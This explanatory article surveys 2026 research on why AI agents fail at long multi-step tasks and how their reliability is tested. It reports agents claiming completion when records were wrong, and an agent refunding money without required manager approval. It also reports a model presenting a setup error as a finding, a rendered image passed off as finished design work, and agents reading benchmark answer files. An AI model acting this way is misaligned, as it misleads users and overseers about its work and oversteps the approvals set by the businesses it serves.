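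Self-conditioning may also be largely a problem of models that answer without reasoning first. When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 did not drop even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, instructions to check their work did not fully fix the problem, but removing old turns from the context reduced it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including household tasks and web shopping, so engineers can't assume their own agents are free of it.

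Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, both at 80% accuracy.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sinha and colleagues hoped their results would help settle an argument. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could gradually enlarge. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023.

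On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on the largest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models only delay this collapse and have the same fundamental limitations as ordinary models.

In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the test was at fault because models were hitting limits on the length of their output and some of the puzzles were impossible. He also pointed out that a long solution isn't necessarily a hard one. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes many moves, but a simple rule gives each of them. He recommended accepting other forms of solution to separate knowing the method from writing out every move.

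The objection about impossible puzzles was right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the Apple team had included river-crossing puzzles with no solution, and a score of zero on those does not measure a model's ability. The objection about output length is weaker. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, which always has a solution, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. The models never reached that limit, so output length was not the main obstacle there.

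To explain why accuracy collapses on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave models a simple rule for finding each move and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The models didn't have to work out a solution, but their accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the curve that the attention formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point about Apple's own runs, in which models followed the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake.

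The collapse is therefore real, but unreliable execution explains it better than a failure to learn the method. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Someone who needs all 1,023 moves gets a wrong answer either way, but has more options if the model has learned the method. The model can write a short program that prints the moves, and a system that split the puzzle into single moves has since completed more than a million of them without an error.

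### Less reasoning for each task

In Apple's tests, models wrote less reasoning once puzzles grew too large for them to solve, although they were well below their output limit. This finding still stands after the debate over Apple's results, and it is harder to explain than the others.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found a similar cutback when a prompt contains several unrelated tasks. For each model, they selected tasks that it solved alone in all three attempts. A task with an 80% success rate would pass that filter about half the time, so they measured single-task accuracy again with fresh runs. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks, unchanged, into one prompt and graded each answer separately. Accumulated error can't lower this per-task score, so if the tasks didn't affect one another, the model would get each one right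 as often as it did alone.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it was given ten questions in one prompt. Every open model Li and colleagues tested also lost accuracy, and models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning lost the most. Accuracy did not fall this way on two sets of questions that need little reasoning. Most responses used less than a quarter of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, so a lack of space did not cause the drop.

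Li and colleagues labelled each task in the prompt so that they could count the reasoning tokens that an open model spent on it. If T(k) is the number of tokens spent on a task when k tasks share the prompt, then approximately

T(k) / T(1) = kᵐ

The median value of m across models and sets of tasks was −0.54. At that value, when a model is given three tasks together (k = 3), each task gets 55% of the reasoning it would get alone. With ten tasks (k = 10), each gets 29%, so all ten together get only about 2.9 times as much reasoning as one task alone.

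The cut in reasoning was roughly proportional, whether a task normally took a lot of reasoning or a little. As an invented example, suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on an easy question that needs 200, and 8,000 on a hard one that needs 5,000. In a prompt with ten tasks, it uses 290 tokens on the easy question and still gets it right, but it uses only 2,300 on the hard one and gets it wrong. In the experiments, the tasks that failed were also the ones that normally took long reasoning. An airline that pasted ten refund claims into one prompt to save money could expect most of the errors to be in the complicated claims.

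Two interventions support this account. When Li and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short on single tasks, it failed on the same kinds of task, usually more often. When they put sturdy tasks into large groups and fragile ones into small groups or alone, the models used 43% fewer tokens on average with no loss of accuracy. This required measuring which tasks were fragile for each model. Fragility correlated at 0.81 between different group sizes within a model, but at only 0.24 between different models. A list of fragile tasks for one model is therefore of little use for another, or perhaps for its successor.

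The evidence is thinner for Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues could trace the reasoning for each task only in open models, where the exponent ranged from −0.88 to −0.04. When Claude answered questions in groups of six, its output per question fell by only 18%, whereas the median exponent would give a 62% cut in reasoning. Its accuracy on the full set of questions, including those it didn't always get right alone, fell by 0.9 points. The 7-point loss applies to larger groups and to questions it had always answered correctly alone.

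The tasks were also independent of each other, unlike the steps of a refund, where the amount depends on the rule. Li and colleagues have not tested dependent steps, and they don't know why the reasoning shrinks. They suggest that it may also shrink during a long agent run, as tool results and earlier work pile up. They recommend keeping an agent's context short and passing steps that need heavy reasoning to a second agent that starts with an empty context.

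### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If models fail at combinations because they were trained on the steps separately, training them on combinations should help.

In September 2026, He, Li and colleagues tested this on three small models, mainly Qwen3-4B, in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The tasks involved data structures, the ways programs arrange stored information. One version of each model practised single operations, such as inserting a number at a given place in a list. Another version practised sequences of operations and was rewarded only if the final result was right. Both versions had the same number of training steps.

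The version that practised single operations often got better at them but improved little, if at all, on sequences. Practising sequences improved performance on sequences, and that version did about as well on single operations too. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model had to merge at the end. All versions were nearly perfect on the single operations in these tasks, but as the tasks got longer, the accuracy of the version trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the whole task.

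He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the failure rate of a whole task:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations as they occur in training. C grows when the whole task leads to situations that are rare in the training data, and it is never smaller than the number of steps. With ε = 1% and 20 steps, the bound is 20% at best, close to the 18% that pⁿ gives. If one of those situations is five times rarer in training than in the task, C is at least 100, so the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing. A model could score very well on single operations and still reach a situation halfway through a task that its training hardly covered.

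A small trial with tool calls gave the same result. Models that practised requests needing one call did not learn to handle requests needing several, while practising requests that needed several helped with both. But this training helped only modestly when a new task needed a skill that the model had not practised, and all the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to stop models from reasoning less about each task when tasks are grouped. Li and colleagues compared three successive training stages of one open model, OLMo 3 7B. Reasoning per task shrank at a similar rate in all three, but the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy for the same reduction. Li and colleagues suggest training models directly on grouped tasks so that they learn to divide their reasoning better.

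### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different points in a task. Interference or too little reasoning can cause a first error, and self-conditioning can then make further errors more likely. A moderate version of the pattern-matching account also remains plausible, in which models may have general procedures but still do worse on combinations that were rare in training. He and colleagues found this weaker performance on rare combinations, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect it.

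Two of the explanations seem to conflict. If every extra token adds noise to attention, longer reasoning should do harm, yet Li and colleagues found that shorter reasoning does. Raju and Netrapalli propose a mechanism that could reconcile the two. When a model writes down an intermediate result, it has to choose one definite token, which removes any internal error too small to change the choice, so the next step starts from a clean value. If they are right, a model that cuts its reasoning short goes longer between these corrections, and more of its small errors grow large enough to matter. The counting experiments don't fit this explanation well. Dai and Fan found that reasoning versions of models often used several times as many tokens as ordinary versions but could count little further, and sometimes less far.

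None of these studies measured all the causes on the same model and task, so we don't know how much each contributes. An engineer can still test for them in a particular system. Suppose the refund agent applies a fare rule correctly when asked about it alone, but wrongly in the middle of a case. The engineer can rerun that step with the earlier mistakes corrected, with more room for reasoning, or in a fresh context that contains only the booking and the policy. If it still fails in the fresh context, the separate test was probably easier than the real step, perhaps because its wording indicated which rule to look for.

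## What goes wrong when models are given real multi-step work?

Most of the experiments on combined steps used arithmetic, puzzles or exam questions, because the answers are easy to score. In 2026, several groups tested models on work more like what people delegate, such as editing a ledger, changing a hotel booking or planning a research project.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how well models preserve a document they edit repeatedly. Microsoft Research released its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April. It covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and crystallography to music notation, and has 310 sets of files, each built around a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each set also includes related files that the edits don't need, as a real work folder would.

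Grading a long series of edits normally means paying an expert to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that a model can undo. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits it into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. A full run chains ten of these round trips, each counting as two interactions and starting from the previous one's output.

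Each field has its own program, which splits the original and final documents into parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't change the score, but writing 800 g lowers it sharply. General-purpose similarity measures, including ratings by GPT 5.4, explained at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

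The table gives the average scores of six of the 19 models, where 100 means that the document came back intact.

| | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and scores were rising fast, with only 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Even so, the three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average by the end.

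GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after two interactions but were almost 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial would have given little warning of the gap. Extrapolating from the first round trip with pⁿ would have overestimated later losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip, which projects to 72% after ten, but it kept 81%. The test's design may explain some of the difference. Most documents had fewer than ten edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and an edit that worked once would probably work again. Losses still continued when Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 interactions, and GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7.

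### A few large errors

In a single run, many round trips are almost perfect and then one goes badly wrong, even though average scores decline gradually. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for more than 80% of the total loss in every model. Over 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had at least one. Stronger models had critical failures later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

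Errors like these are easy to miss in a trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips. Someone who tried it once on each of ten unrelated documents would have about an even chance of seeing no critical failures, and might reasonably decide it was safe.

Weaker models mostly delete content, while the strongest mostly keep it but introduce errors. These errors can be harder to detect than deletions, since counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a missing entry but not a changed amount.

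GPT 5.2 did worse on edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its contents, than on local changes to the text. Each extra 1,000 tokens in a document lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Removing the unneeded files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

The scores don't measure whether the model did each edit correctly. If it files a Hack Club expense under the wrong category, merging the files by date still restores the ledger and hides the mistake. But users rarely ask for an edit and then its reversal, and an error in either step can lower the score. So a score of 80.9 doesn't mean that a fifth of an ordinary user's document will be wrong after 20 requests.

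### Tools, and what the test leaves out

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out every changed file in full. To test whether tools would reduce the damage, Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with it, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4, the strongest of the four, fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

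With tools, the models made around 8 to 12 calls per task and read two to five times as many tokens as without them. They wrote files directly more often than they ran code, although GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for GPT 4.1. The benchmark excludes edits that a short program can do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so tools may help more in ordinary office work.

After the paper attracted a lot of attention, Microsoft published a clarification in May, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work that nobody checks between steps. The benchmark doesn't measure whether users get their tasks done or are satisfied, and its simple harness doesn't represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight.

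These limits on the result are fair, but the clarification includes no figures for how much the extra measures help, and Microsoft sells systems of this kind. A company that relies on them would need to measure the damage with its own tools and documents.

### Business records that look right

A user can see a corrupted ledger on screen, but when an agent changes records in a company's database, the customer usually sees only the agent's closing message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room, away from the lifts. The agent finds the booking and tells her it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, which she discovers at check-in.

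ThinkingBox is a test environment for detecting failures like this. Li, Ko and colleagues used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) to run 18 models on 507 tasks, 20 times each. The tasks come from five invented organisations: a retailer, a travel company, a car insurer, an online bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. They typically need four to nine actions, under company policies of up to 3,700 words. A second model plays the customer or employee and gives details only when asked. Each attempt starts with a fresh database, and a program then compares its records with the correct ones. In 30 tasks, another model also checks the agent's last reply, for example to see whether it warned the traveller that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

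Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* (2026) reports how many failures would have looked like successes without this comparison. Twelve of the models made 121,680 attempts, of which 79,853 failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent used at least one tool that changes records, received no error from its last tool call, and ended with a message signalling completion. Those runs make up about 44% of all attempts. The share could differ for the best models alone, since the twelve together failed almost two-thirds of the time.

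The final database was wrong in 99% of failed attempts, as expected, since a wrong database is what makes nearly all of these tasks count as failed. A field had the wrong value in 78% of failures, the agent made a change nobody had asked for in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25%. Many failures had more than one of these faults.

Averaged across models, about 80% of failures involved an agent not recovering from a tool error, an unmet condition or an empty search result. Sometimes the agent carried on as though the action had worked. The customer would not see the earlier error, and a monitor that checked only the last tool response would miss it too. Microsoft cautions that these failure labels describe what happened in the run and may not identify the underlying cause.

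In other runs, the agent did what the customer wanted but broke the rules. One traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that needs a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller it was done.

### The same task, twenty times

Repeating every task 20 times also shows how differently two models with similar averages can behave.

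| | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Mixed results | Tasks failed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after further training | 60.8% | 107 | 339 | 61 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally accurate, but Opus 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks every time. It also failed more than twice as many every time. Kimi-K3 found a solution to almost every task at least once and could seldom repeat it. (These are Microsoft's counts. For Kimi-K3, Li, Ko and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6%, whereas 68 tasks would be 13.4%.)

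As with GPT-5 on τ-bench, failures are easier to manage when they fall on the same tasks every time than when they are scattered. With Kimi-K3, the result on four tasks in five might change from run to run, so an insurer's past success with a type of claim would be a much less reliable guide to the next one. Newer models don't necessarily do better on both average score and consistency. GPT-6 Astra's average was about 58%, seven points below GPT-5.4's, yet it passed 231 tasks every time.

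The last row of the table shows Qwen3.8-27B after Microsoft gave it 50 steps of reinforcement learning on 187 other tasks, rewarding only attempts that passed the same kind of final check. The number of benchmark tasks it passed on every attempt rose by 69, though the number it passed at least once fell by seven. In the hotel case, it left the booking and the payment alone in all 20 attempts. The benchmark and training tasks are invented and share a design, and Microsoft hasn't measured whether the improvement carries over to unrelated settings.

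### Requests that change on the way

An agent can also go wrong because the request it receives differs from the one the user made. Larger systems often use one model, the orchestrator, to divide up the work and write instructions for other models. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that when orchestrators passed on search requests, they often added details the user hadn't given.

For books, models typically added the author or the medium, such as "novel". When forced to delegate, GPT-5 specified the medium in up to 98% of queries about books published before its training cutoff. Most of the authors that models added for these books were correct. For books published after the cutoff, only 4% to 6% of GPT-5's additions about the medium were correct, and the authors that models added through delegation were all wrong. A language model identified the changes, so the exact percentages depend on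 its judgment.

The orchestrator's guesses are therefore least reliable for new things, which are often what people most need to look up. The second model may then search correctly for the wrong book. In the refund example, an orchestrator might turn "my ticket" into "her flexible ticket", and the agent that computes the refund would have no information showing that this was wrong. Checking the result against the agent's instruction wouldn't reveal the error, so someone would have to check it against the passenger's own message.

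### Questions over health records

Answering a question about a patient may take one fact from the record or a chain of inferences from several facts. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of inferences a question needs. Each extra inference multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.80 for GPT-5.4, by 0.72 for a Claude model and by 0.58 for the older GPT-4o.

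To see what these ratios mean, suppose each model answers 90% of one-step questions correctly, which is odds of 9 to 1. On four-step questions, those odds shrink three times, once for each added step. GPT-5.4 would then get 82% right, the Claude model 77% and GPT-4o 64%. A hospital that tested a model mostly on simple look-ups would overestimate how well the model handles complicated patients.

Longer records didn't cause the decline. An audit planned in advance found that it didn't come from questions in which part of the record had been cut off. The models already used more computation on harder questions, and the decline didn't become significantly less steep with extended thinking, structured written working, or a thinking budget five times as large.

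The study concludes that the models lack some ability that extra computation can't supply. The result doesn't fully support this, because a test can miss a moderate improvement. Questions with more steps may also be harder for other reasons, such as involving rarer conditions. But the step count can be useful even if it isn't what makes the questions harder. Before any model answers a type of question, a hospital could count the inferences it needs and require a clinician to review the answers if the count is above some number.

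### Work without a fixed answer

Unlike a database field, much professional work has no single correct result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

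*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the results in October. The best of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two models' successors and four other models. None of these six met the standard, although the two successors led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

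A score of 65% may leave more than a third of the work to do, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needs judgment, where METR also found models weak. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into the chart that it was hard to read.

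A mistake by GPT-6 Astra was more dangerous than that chart, which was visibly poor. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. As with the misread airline ticket, the later steps were reasonable given an earlier mistake. Someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to question the finding, which was interesting but false.

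*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares several models' attempts at a freelance bathroom design project. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A client who saw only the picture might well have paid for the design.

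Epoch's test is small, and its staff set the standard for their own jobs, but it still shows that a model can meet that standard. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Being usually right is good enough for charts because people can often tell at a glance whether one is acceptable. But checking a pilot experiment can mean going through its settings and raw results.

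### Mostly right, and very uneven

In most of these cases, the work was largely sound. The ledger kept nearly all its entries, the hotel agent found the right booking, and most runs of the pilot experiment returned an answer. But one altered amount, missing approval or bad setting was enough to make the result unusable, and the error left few visible signs. A reviewer who checks only a few lines of such a result will probably miss it.

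How often this happens depends heavily on the kind of work. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, was ready for 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field for which most models were ready (17 of 19). Models also did better on repetitive, tightly structured files, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules, than on recipes or fiction. They may do better on code because developers can train them on it with automatic tests, which few other professions have.

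Results on business tasks vary almost as much. In Microsoft's first ThinkingBox results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 75% of attempts in retail but only 15% in car insurance. Claude Opus 5.5 was more even, completing 81% in retail and 68% in car insurance, but only 54% in travel. The hardest field also differed between models. GPT-6 Astra was weakest in car insurance, GPT-5.4 in consulting and Kimi-K3 at the bank's IT desk. An insurer therefore can't rely on a retailer's good experience with the same model, and it may need to repeat its own tests when it changes models.

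## How is reliability tested before use, and how many tests are enough?

An airline that runs its refund agent once on each of a hundred past requests learns roughly how often the agent succeeds. But it has to repeat requests to find out whether the agent gets the same one right consistently, and vary the conditions to find out what happens when a passenger writes in a hurry or the booking system times out. It also has to work out how much confidence a given number of successes justifies.

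### Repeating tasks and changing the conditions

At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Rabanser and colleagues published a detailed protocol for testing reliability. They applied it to 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and to GAIA, a set of 165 questions that can take several steps, such as searching the web and reading a spreadsheet. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right.

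They first ran every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to rule out random choice of tokens. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so these ran with their providers' defaults.

Next they had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that kept all the information but imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For example, one carefully worded question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

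They also made tools fail by giving each tool call a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. This test is milder than it sounds, because in the published pseudocode the test software itself retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens for 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls.

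Another set of runs changed the format of the data without changing its content. A field named "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure at 14:00:00 became one at 2:00 PM. An agent should still be able to complete the task after these changes, but it may fail if it relies on the data's exact layout.

After finishing a task, the agent was asked to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check or cancelling a booking the customer wanted to keep. It graded how serious the violations were, and the worst one counted as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

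### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues sort the results into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Its main component is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, the task's score is

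outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. At p = 0.5 the score is (1 − 1)² = 0, because the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. At p = 0.9 it is 0.8² = 0.64, and at p = 1 it is 1. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the figure is useful only alongside accuracy. The other components measure whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

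Running each task only five times inflates this score somewhat. If the true success rate is p, the average score from K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because some of its tasks will have the same result in four or all five runs by luck.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users write carelessly scores 0.9 for that change.

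Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches what happened. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with their version of the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They report calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. They measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

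Safety here has a narrow meaning, which is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters, as with an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

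The Brier score depends on accuracy, although the reliability scores were meant to be independent of it. Suppose an agent can't predict which tasks it will fail, so it always states its average success rate, p, as its confidence. Its score will be 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. Some of the measured gain in reliability therefore double-counts the gain in accuracy.

### Results for 15 models

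The study's public dashboard gives the scores behind the finding that reliability rose much less than accuracy. The table compares three of the 15 models on the τ-bench tasks, using scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
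|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks with a violation | 64% | 5% | 6% |

Accuracy almost quadrupled between the oldest and the newest of these models. More than four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability came from predictability, the score that accuracy inflates. Consistency rose by only 0.1, and robustness didn't rise at all. However, Claude 3 Haiku's robustness score of 0.98 means little, because it passes only about five tasks in 26 and so has few successes to lose.

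The drop in violations is large and useful. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations in every model, which is a problem for an airline. Both the counts and the severity grades depend on GPT-4o's judgment.

Progress was slower on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier because it offers the agent a small set of possible actions, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

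| | Accuracy | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The newer models' confidence ratings matched their overall success rate more closely, but were worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one only 57% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On τ-bench, recent models have generally become better at separating the two, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was close to chance there too, at 52%.

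Rewording questions hurt performance more than broken tools did. Most models scored near 1 for faults and changed formats, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows scores for rewording between 0.66 and 1.00. At 0.66, a model loses about a third of its correct answers when users type carelessly. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures better than rewording. Part of the reason is probably that the fault test was mild. Rewording can also lead an agent to start with a different web search, whereas a failed tool call at least produces an error message.

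The study uses only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and has only 26 airline tasks, so each of those tasks accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The models are also no longer the latest. In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none released after May, so it has no figures for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Errors in the tests themselves

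τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 in 2025. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench describes what was wrong. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy said it must not cancel, so an agent that followed the policy failed the test. Some tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

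Removing the faulty tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% to 71.8% and its predictability from 0.56 to 0.78. When an agent solves a task and reports that it is confident, a wrong answer key makes it look overconfident.

Faults in a test can also help the agent. While preparing the final version of the study, the Princeton team found that agents on GAIA could open a folder containing the correct answers. Some file paths revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team fixed these faults and added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

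The team also had to correct its consistency formula after four readers reported a mistake. The original formula scored any task on which the five runs disagreed as zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times.

An airline that builds a test from its own past refunds will have similar problems, because its clerks made mistakes too. When the agent disagrees with the record, someone needs to read the case before counting it as a failure. Someone also needs to read a sample of the cases where the two agree, since the agent can make the same mistake as the clerk.

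### Would better models make these tests unnecessary?

A model that got everything right would also be perfectly consistent, and a confidence rating of 100% would be accurate for every answer. Developers might therefore seem to have no need to measure reliability separately if they could make models more capable instead.

Rabanser and colleagues answer that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic agent tasks. Below that, accuracy doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differed greatly in this respect in Microsoft's tests.

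They add that researchers keep making harder benchmarks, so models will probably stay well short of perfect scores. This part of the reply is weaker, because a fixed job such as handling airline refunds doesn't get harder, and a model might well approach 100% on it. The objection becomes stronger as that happens, since (2p − 1)² approaches 1 along with p. But the airline would still need tests to confirm that its agent had reached that level.

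### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is q, and each test is an independent draw from the work it will do. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. An agent that passes 100 tests without a failure could plausibly still fail about 3% of the time. It may be much more reliable than that, but 100 tests aren't enough to establish it.

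Solving for n gives the number of tests needed to support a stated success rate. The last column applies if the tester decides beforehand to accept one failure.

| Success rate to show | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

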